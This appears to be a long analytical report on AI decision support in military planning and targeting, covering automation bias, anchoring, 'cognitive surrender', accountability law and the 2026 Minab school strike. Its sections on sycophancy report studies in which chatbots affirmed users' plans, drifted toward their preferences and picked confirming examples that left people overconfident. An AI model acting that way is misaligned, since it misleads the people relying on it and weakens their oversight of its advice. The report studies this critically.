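IEMed (2025) argues that the large number of targets struck suggests that people were not meaningfully in control. The number isn't enough to show this unless we also know how many people did the checking. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, or 26 days for 20 officers working 12-hour shifts. An army could assign that many officers, though ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether to kill someone.

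### How both accounts could be true

People in the experiments made only a few decisions and had no queue to clear. An operator who has to clear hundreds of names before the end of a shift must limit the attention they give each one, however sceptical they are. Even if officers approve a smaller share of a machine's suggestions, the number of strikes can rise. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, strikes would still increase from 80 to 1,825.

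Orders could explain quick approvals too. The NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, as saying that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian killed for one high-level militant. In the Gaza war it was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, according to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which cites soldiers' testimony. A change of that size would come from commanders, and participants in an experiment are under no such orders. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's automation bias from procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who approves a name in 20 seconds may be following such procedures.

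Repetition and a record of success can also make initially cautious operators less careful. An operator who checks ten names from a list that is 90% accurate has a 35% chance of finding no mistakes, and may conclude that checking wastes time. In war, the operator may never learn that an approved target was a civilian. Experiments with only ten aircraft or 12 video clips are too short for this complacency to develop.

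An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same personnel several hundred recommendations over several days, with known errors hidden among them. Researchers could vary the workload, orders and feedback, and count the errors each group caught. Without such an experiment, the good evidence from the Israeli experiments is limited to how personnel respond to a few unfamiliar recommendations, and it is a weak guide to how they behave after a month of war.

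### Why a better system can be more dangerous

The more reliable a system becomes, the less its supervisor has to do, and the less likely the supervisor is to notice when it fails. Researchers who study how people supervise machines call this loss of vigilance part of the "control problem". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without losing concentration. She also pointed out that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the task, the human supervisor has no sound way to decide which of the computer's answers to accept.

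A system with fewer errors can therefore do more harm than the one it replaces. The figures in this example are invented.

| Errors the system makes in 1,000 recommendations | Share that the officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 40 | 25% | 30 |
| 5 | 0% | 5 |

The second system makes less than half as many errors as the first, but the number that get past the officer rises by half. The danger falls only when the system becomes so reliable that supervision hardly matters, as with a car's automatic gearbox. On this argument, organisations should generally keep such systems out of high-stakes decisions unless the systems make far fewer errors than a skilled person.

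Experiments support the first part of this argument. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Training may not solve the problem, because researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices. The West Point results are more encouraging, but a cadet who resists one wrong recommendation in a 12-minute survey may not resist one after six months with a system that has almost always been right.

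In military planning, engineers can show that software calculates fuel better than a logistics officer, but nobody can easily show that it assesses enemy intentions better. If a planning assistant is excellent at calculating fuel, officers may also trust its assessments of the enemy because both come from the same program.

### From targets to plans

The terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" apply only to advice that can be right or wrong. If an assistant recommends relieving a battalion and the commander puts a bridge first, that isn't necessarily algorithm aversion, because the choice depends on priorities. The terms do apply to the facts behind the recommendation, such as how long the battalion's water will last.

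Planners may rely on machines for those facts more than the Australian trainees did. The trainees could look at the stranger's hands, but a staff officer can't see the enemy reserve 40 kilometres away and often has only reports that the same software has summarised. However, planners usually have hours rather than seconds, so they can check if they choose to.

The Israeli participants' caution may not carry over to routine staff work either. Unlike a strike recommendation that comes with an estimate of civilian deaths, a movement table or a draft list of unit boundaries doesn't make the stakes obvious, although the officers of the 101st Airborne brigade warned that errors in such documents could lead troops to fire on their own side. Officers may therefore be less suspicious of a machine when it prepares the paperwork an attack depends on than when it recommends the attack.

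The effect of explanation is also uncertain. In the Israeli study, the added detail gave participants more information about the basis for a recommendation. But a language model will write reasons for almost any course of action, including a bad one, and those reasons may contain no new evidence. If they reduce aversion as much as the source data did, officers will trust the advice more without having anything more to check.

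Officers also rarely just accept or reject a draft plan. They edit it, keep some parts and argue about others, and how the machine's answer affects that discussion is a separate question. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, an essay in War on the Rocks, warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander before anyone weighs the alternatives. If the software drops the plan to wait a day for reinforcements, even a commander who questions every recommendation has no advice about that plan to accept or reject. This is closest to an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure.

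## How machine answers gain authority and change staff discussion

An answer can influence a headquarters staff for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. American commanders in Vietnam gave numbers this kind of influence decades before language models could write plans.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

The US headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), could seldom measure progress in a guerrilla war by the cities it captured, so it relied heavily on statistics. One of the most important was the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops reported after a fight. According to Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, officers who reported low counts risked their promotion, and many counted dead civilians as soldiers or invented a figure. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals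 who had commanded in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports in the Army War College's online journal that 64% replied and that 61% of those called the body counts "often inflated".

The totals may still have been roughly right. Moïse thinks enemy deaths that no American could count at least balanced the false reports. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, puts the error at no more than 15 to 20% and argues that MACV, which collected more than 180 measures, knew the body count's limits. On this account, most of the damage happened in the field. Officers on tours of six or twelve months could raise the body count more easily than they could win over a village, so they went looking for fights. One division reported 10,899 enemy dead in one operation but only 748 captured weapons, about one for every 15 bodies.

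Even a correct body count wouldn't have shown who was winning. MACV hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Askonas writes that the US military vastly underestimated how many deaths the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could limit its losses by choosing when to fight.

A bitter joke about the war makes a similar point. As the military historian James Willbanks told it in a 2017 documentary, officials in 1967 put everything they could quantify, from ships to ammunition, on punch cards and fed them into the computers in the Pentagon's basement. They asked when the United States would win and went home for the weekend. On Monday they found a single card that read, "You won in 1965."

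Willbanks called the story apocryphal. In another version, the incoming Nixon administration asks the question in 1969 and the answer is 1964. However, Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) cites a real *Wall Street Journal* item from October 1967. The item reported that strategists wanted a "victory index", one number combining infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Intelligence officials couldn't calculate one and got orders to keep trying.

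### Why a weak answer can sound strong

An exact number looks as if somebody measured it. In January 1966 MACV listed 39,175 political personnel and 103,573 guerrillas and militia on the enemy side. The first figure stayed the same until October 1967, and the second changed only once. Moïse calls these "absurdly precise numbers" and says they were based on so little study that they hardly deserved to be called guesses. An officer who had said "perhaps 100,000, perhaps twice that" would probably have faced questions. A language model can likewise write that a plan has a 73% chance of success without having calculated anything.

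Official endorsement makes a number harder to change. By the summer of 1967, the lowest figures MACV's analysts could defend implied a total enemy strength of well over 400,000, but the press had been given 297,000. MACV's intelligence chief told officers that the headquarters "will not accept a figure in excess of the current strength figure". When the enemy launched the Tet Offensive on 31 January 1968, MACV's official count of North Vietnamese troops in the South was 55,744. By July, MACV admitted that the January number had been 93,501. An AI tool on an official portal gets a similar endorsement, because an officer may assume that someone has tested it for the job. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that one Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

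A fluent order with the right headings and doctrinal terms used to be evidence that trained people had spent hours on it and had probably argued about it. Denzel, writing in War on the Rocks about planning at US Forces Japan, found that language models sharply reduced the time and effort needed to produce an internally coherent plan. Polished writing is therefore much weaker evidence that anyone has thought carefully about the plan. The 101st Airborne brigade, for example, found errors in well-written drafts.

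Completeness has a similar effect, because a draft with a paragraph under every heading doesn't show what its author never considered. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, some with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. The AI averaged 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 64.5. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, with gaps of nearly a full standard deviation. The AI also shared more facts and gave more reasons, so length may not explain the ratings.

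A plan that arrives within a minute has the advantage of being first. The staff starts work on it, and anyone who wants to start over must persuade colleagues to give up a finished document for one that doesn't exist yet. The pressure to accept a quick answer grows during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of fighting, forces are getting through their prepared target lists and demanding new targets.

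A model has no rank or face. An officer who doubts a colleague's estimate can ask where it came from, remember how the last one turned out and notice if the colleague hesitates. If the officer asks a model where its estimate came from, the reply is only more generated text. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that these systems remove "signals about who the author is", which readers need when they judge a report. A tank officer's view on river crossings deserves more trust than a lawyer's, but the two may sound alike after a model has rewritten them.

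### "The machine said it was okay"

Several of these influences may have affected a war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. A team on a course for theatre army staffs was planning for US Army Pacific with Donovan, the Scale AI system that ran on GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, but the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed it.

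Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. Wilcox and Metcalf report that it anchored the team's thinking and the players recognised the flaw 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed course so late that it nearly lost the game.

This is one case with a model that is now old. No other team received the same flawed plan from a human officer, so nobody knows whether players would have dropped a human's plan sooner. The team also found the flaw within half an hour, which might be soon enough in a real headquarters. Still, the player gave Donovan's approval as a reason to ignore a problem that the team had already found. Donovan had proposed the plan, so its approval was not an independent check.

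### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull that the first answer seen exerts on later judgment. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate)/(advice − own first estimate)

Suppose a planner thinks the enemy reserve needs 20 hours to reach the river, a model's estimate is 30, and the planner settles on 26. The planner has moved 6 of the 10 hours towards the model's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the adviser is as accurate as the planner and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5. In earlier studies, people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average.

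Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing an AI's estimates. Each time, they judged half the images under a time limit. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less. The experts became more accurate overall, but they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Under the time limit, these mistakes were larger but no more frequent.

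Giving an accurate adviser equal weight is reasonable. Some of the apparent influence may also be coincidence, since experts who ignored the AI would still have moved towards its answer whenever a second look brought them closer to the truth. The larger mistakes under time pressure are harder to excuse, and staffs often work in those conditions.

The order in which people see information matters too. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made an estimate after seeing a high or low number either before or after they read background information. When the number came before the reading, their estimates were on average 51% of the way from that number to the truth. When it came after, they were 68% of the way. If the enemy reserve needs 30 hours and an officer is shown a figure of 10, these percentages correspond to an estimate of about 20 hours when the figure comes before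 the reading and 24 when it comes after. The numbers in the experiment were not AI advice. But students at the Marine Command and Staff College were more likely to use a language model during mission analysis than in later steps, according to War on the Rocks, so a model's answer can reach a staff before its members have formed their own views.

### Homogenised reasoning

Anchoring pulls one person towards an answer. If many people use the same model, their answers may also become more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models favour common styles, opinions and ways of reasoning, and that users gradually adopt them. A journal published a version in March 2026, and Defense One describes it as an Air Force Research Laboratory paper with Dehghani among its authors.

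The paper only reviews other people's experiments, so it gives no figure for the size of the effect on a staff. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people working unaided, but the ideas were less varied. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote with a model designed to favour one side of an issue. In a survey afterwards, the participants' own answers had shifted towards that side.

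The loss of variety is easy to miss because each person's work may improve. Suppose five officers each list four things the enemy might do, and together they name 14 different ones. With help from the same model, each lists six, but the lists overlap so much that the staff has only eight different possibilities to discuss.

Dehghani also told Defense One that the step-by-step style of these models can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. This is plausible, but the review includes no test of it with intelligence analysts. A hunch that nobody can explain is also hard for other staff to check.

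### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, ran three experiments with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a truck and its trailer weigh 11 tonnes together, and the truck weighs 10 tonnes more than the trailer. The trailer weighs half a tonne, though many people first think it weighs one.

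In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time.

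| Situation | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Average confidence was 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong answers. In the third, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback.

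Nobody told participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments in advance which answers were wrong, so the results don't support Defense One's report that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". The results are also less bleak than the word "surrender" suggests. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people kept following it at the same rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong almost two-thirds of the time before they were better off without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but confidence rose by about 12 points and accuracy by only about 5. That gap is a problem in a staff discussion, where the most confident person often speaks first and longest.

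People may not give way so easily on questions without a right answer. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants found the AI more convincing but didn't act differently. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be due to chance. When the AI suggested an amount, its suggestions averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it had moved towards its users' preferences.

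### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe. In the donation experiment, the AI affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how such agreement can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly.

Suppose an intelligence officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the enemy will defend the far bank and a 40% chance that it will withdraw. A report of fresh trenches is 80% likely if the enemy means to defend and 30% likely if it means to withdraw. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, one such report raises the officer's estimate from 60% to 80%, and a second raises it to 91%. These updates are correct if the reports are a fair sample. But if a model chose the reports because the officer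 had said the enemy would defend, they provide no information about the enemy. Batista and Griffiths, of Princeton, prove that, on average, people in this position get no closer to the truth, but each tends to become surer of their first guess.

An online experiment tested the idea with 557 people. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that they increase by two. Over three rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave further examples, and people revised their guesses and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The sequence 8, 10, 12 would fit the guess "increase by two", while 2, 8, 14 would contradict it.

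| The chatbot's examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, with no instructions about which examples to choose, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. With a chatbot told to praise their thinking, 11.8% of people found the rule, so flattery alone was not the main problem. Examples chosen to fit a guess can mislead even when all of them are true. An officer who asks a model for evidence that the enemy will defend may receive only accurate reports and still become overconfident. But the chatbot task was abstract and took about five minutes, and a staff has other sources that may contradict the model.

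### What has been shown in soldiers

The War College game is the only evidence here that directly shows a model's answer anchoring a military team, and it had no comparison group. The controlled experiments on anchoring, cognitive surrender and sycophancy tested civilians, and the studies behind the claim about homogenised reasoning didn't test military staffs either.

Soldiers could be more or less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets did so about half as often as civilians, but each cadet worked alone, without a commander waiting for an answer. Officers also learn to work quickly and to use the products their headquarters provides, which could make them slower to challenge an official system. Experience should help if Rosbach and colleagues' result for pathologists carries over to planners, but planners have far fewer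 wars to learn from than pathologists have tissue samples.

### When a machine might improve the discussion

Military staffs had groupthink and deference to rank long before they had AI. In 1967, MACV's commanders wanted low figures for enemy strength, so their analysts presented figures they believed were too low. One of the analysts later published an account called "Being Ordered to Lie".

A captain who would hesitate to tell a colonel that the plan lacks fuel may be willing to report that the software has flagged a shortage, because the software has no career to protect. A model's lack of rank makes a bad answer hard to question, but it can also make a good objection easier to raise, such as the awkward questions that AI produced for the 101st Airborne brigade. A model can also fill gaps in a staff's expertise, as Small Wars Journal reported, so it may identify a problem that nobody in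 the room knows enough to notice.

People aren't always good at disagreeing either. In the donation experiment, hardly any adviser of either kind openly challenged the other person's plan. A model can at least be instructed to object every time, no matter whom it is advising.

But someone has to give that instruction, and the person with the most power over a discussion may least want to hear objections. A general in 1967 who asked a sycophantic model whether 297,000 was a reasonable figure would probably have received several good reasons for it. A model that had only MACV's official lists couldn't have known about the missing units. Objections also don't always help people find the truth. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, examples that contradicted people's guesses made them much less confident than examples that fitted them, but the difference in how many people found the rule could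 be due to chance. People learned most from examples chosen without regard to what they believed.

### Evidence of a net gain or loss

To find out whether models improve staff discussion, researchers would have to compare staffs working on the same problem with and without a model. They could hide a flaw in a draft plan, such as requiring more fuel than the brigade has. They would tell some staffs that a model wrote the draft and others that an experienced colonel did, while a third group would plan without a draft. If staffs took longer to abandon the model's draft than the colonel's, the machine's authority would be the likely cause. If they took equally long, the problem would be that staffs anchor on any early draft, and replacing the model with a colonel wouldn't solve it.

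Observers could count the different courses of action that each staff discussed and note the rank of everyone who raised an objection. They could also compare each officer's confidence with the facts. Experienced officers who didn't know which staffs had used AI would then judge the final plans. Discussing fewer options could be harmless, because the model might have helped the staff discard bad ones early. It would be a loss if the plan the judges preferred came up often in discussions without the model but rarely in those with it.

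A few war games aren't enough to settle this. Suppose 60% of staffs without a model would find the hidden flaw within half an hour, but only 40% of staffs with one would. Researchers would need about 100 staffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. They would need fewer if each staff worked through several short problems.

The comparison should include the time a model saves. Losing half an hour to a bad draft matters little if the model usually saves three hours, but it matters a great deal if the enemy attacks in 40 minutes. Researchers would also have to test staffs without AI after they had used it for months, to see whether they could still plan or criticise a plan on their own. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, told Defense One that people who use AI more will use their brains differently and must remain able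 to critique what it shows them. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring such effects.

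## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

A commander signs the order no matter how the staff argued over a model's answer, and officials usually add that the commander is accountable for it. "Accountable" can mean that the commander is legally responsible for the decision, that someone has a duty to give reasons for it, that investigators can reconstruct how it was made, or that the companies and officials who built, bought and approved the software have to answer for their part. An armed force can have one of these kinds of accountability without the others.

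### One bad recommendation

Suppose an AI planning assistant tells a brigade's staff that a surrounded battalion has water for six days, although the battalion last reported four. The assistant recommends taking a bridge before relieving the battalion, and the commander agrees. The fight for the bridge drags on, and the brigade reaches the battalion on the sixth day. By then the battalion has run out of water and surrendered.

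A superior can relieve a commander over a bad result without proving fault, so the commander may well lose the job. Legal punishment would require a court to find that the commander neglected a duty, because no law forbids putting a bridge ahead of a friendly battalion. A commander who used an approved system in the approved way, with staff assigned to check its drafts, has a good defence. The logistics officer who missed the error among 300 other figures that night may have one too.

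The commander can also explain that the bridge could come first because the battalion could hold out for six days. This explanation is honest, but the figure is false. Nobody in the headquarters knows why the assistant wrote "six", and if the inquiry asked the model, it would generate a new explanation. If the assistant had given a balanced plan that hid the choice between the bridge and the battalion, the commander might have had no reason to give.

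To find the cause of an error, investigators need the officer's prompt, the documents the software retrieved, the version of the model, its reply and every later edit. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model misread a report, the software retrieved an old one or an officer typed the wrong number. Entering the prompt again won't show what happened, because the same prompt can get a different reply and the company may have changed the model since.

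In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping logs and the model's written reasoning. The logs would probably be more useful, because the written reasoning is itself generated text and can leave out what led to the answer.

The developer may reply that it never tested the model on water supplies. The contractor that connected the model to the brigade's records may say that the Army supplied the outdated report, and the office that approved the system may say that it approved it only as a drafting tool. All three could be right, in which case the failure was that nobody had the job of making sure the newest report reached the model.

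### Gaps and crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. The manufacturer can't fully predict what they will do and the operator can't fully control them, so it may be unfair to blame either. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons. With decision support, a person still makes the choice, but a similar gap can arise if that person has no practical way to judge the advice.

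Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite danger, in which blame falls on someone who had little control. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it. In the water example, the logistics officer would probably take the blame.

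The main reply to the responsibility gap is that commanders have always relied on fallible advice and remained responsible for their decisions. Intelligence officers misjudge the enemy, and maps show bridges that have fallen down. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) expects militaries to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems as they do when ships run aground. Kahn points out that responsibility doesn't always require direct control. Under the flight manual, an F/A-18 pilot must stay "out of the loop" during takeoff from an aircraft carrier because the computer is more reliable, but the pilot is still responsible. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) writes that faster tools don't lessen the obligations of the people in command.

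Under existing law, a commander who acts on a false estimate can be judged by how the situation appeared to him at the time. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had much of northern Norway destroyed because he expected Soviet forces to pursue his army, but they didn't pursue it in the way he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard in 1948 and acquitted him of that charge. The same standard can apply to an estimate from a language model, where the question is whether it was reasonable for the commander to believe the estimate.

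The strict legal meaning of "command responsibility" is narrower than the reply suggests. Commanders are liable under it if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A model isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, so a commander's liability for following its advice depends mostly on the commander's own duties.

The reply shows that someone can be responsible, but not that the arrangement is fair or will prevent the next mistake. A commander can replace an intelligence officer whose estimates keep proving wrong, but a model may give the same wrong estimate to 50 headquarters at once, and none of their commanders can retrain it. Holding a commander responsible is much easier to justify if the commander had the time and evidence to check the advice and the authority to reject it. An operator with 20 seconds for each name, as in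 the disputed reports about Lavender, has very little time to check.

### What the rules cover

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

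The duty to check a target applies to planners as well as to whoever gives final approval, so a staff officer can't leave all the checking to the commander. It also applies whether the suggestion came from a person or a program. How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time and information available. Software might therefore raise the standard. If a program can compare a target's current and older images in minutes, it becomes harder to argue that there was no time to check them.

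The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes systems that aren't weapon systems.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support therefore falls outside the directive, even when it recommends targets or ranks courses of action. This is surely right for a planning assistant that compares river crossings. Targeting software is a less clear case, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritizing them. A lawyer could argue that software built to direct particular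 missiles is part of a weapon system, but that argument is harder to make about a map program that serves a whole headquarters.

Winning that argument would bring some of the directive's protections, including realistic testing and data sources that personnel can audit. It wouldn't require senior officials to give approval before development and again before use, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from that review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes the broader change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

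Human judgment may also come earlier than the public imagines. At a hearing, Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials that the directive's wording doesn't necessarily mean a person is involved when a system selects or attacks a target, according to the transcript on Capitol Releases.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly includes decision-support systems. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn cites it as a sign that governments recognise the problem. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and training alone may not prevent complacency.

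### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should contain. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December.

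According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the accountability section of NSPM-11 deals mainly with censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. The memorandum also calls for reliable, controllable systems and standard methods of testing them. These requirements would help investigators and buyers if agencies apply them to planning tools.

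Congress has considered two remedies in the annual defence bill. One, Senator Kelly's provision, which the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted, would write the existing directive into law so that the executive branch couldn't quietly weaken it. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, calls this necessary but insufficient, because human control could erode while appearing intact. Enacting the directive unchanged would also leave most decision support uncovered.

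The House committee's text goes further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend the Pentagon's guidelines to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, and that it lists operational planning among the uses. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said a human planning process has built-in checks because many specialists take part, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision.

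The House bill also includes the House Armed Services Committee's proposed programme for reporting AI incidents, which could help people reconstruct what went wrong. These are committee versions from June, and the final law may differ. International rules are even less certain. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that resistance from the US and Russia threatened an agreement in Geneva. Those talks concern autonomous weapons, not planning software.

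### The Iran campaign

The war with Iran tested these arrangements. The United States and Israel began their attack, which the American military calls Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites an account by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that the Maven Smart System combined intelligence, matched units to targets and generated courses of action covering the direction of attack and the weapons to use. In written testimony to Congress, Stanley reported four times as many users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption (Stanley, 2026).

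On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts go as high as 175. Most of the victims were children.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on an analysis of satellite images, reported that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times reported that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

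The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says at least one American analyst flagged the change in 2019, but with a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.

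In September, American media reported the findings of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

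If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, although the company says catching such flaws wasn't its job. Staffing cuts also contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation.

### What AI did at Minab

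News reports about "AI" at Minab often combine separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The target record was out of date | Strong: officials' accounts and satellite images agree |
| Some staff relied on Maven to catch old data | Officials described this finding to the press, but the inquiry is unpublished |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg reported it, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it |
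| A language model chose the site | Not established |
| Software made the final decision | No public evidence supports this |

Maven contains much more than a language model. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show that the school was one of them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. EconoTimes quotes retired general David Petraeus as believing that a human made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

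Officials quoted by Futurism called the strike "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target. That must be true in one sense, since people kept the database, bought the software and approved the strike. But the label can turn the last officer in the chain into a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. Kevin Baker, a scholar of technology quoted by Small Wars Journal, assigns responsibility more widely, writing that some people failed to update a database and others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

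Faster targeting can lead to more wrongful strikes even if the software adds no mistakes. Suppose one target record in 200 is out of date. At 20 strikes a day, a force would hit a wrong site about once every ten days, and might discover the problem before the next one. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would hit about five on the first day. Old records also cause wrongful strikes without AI, so we can't tell from Minab alone whether Maven made such errors more common per strike.

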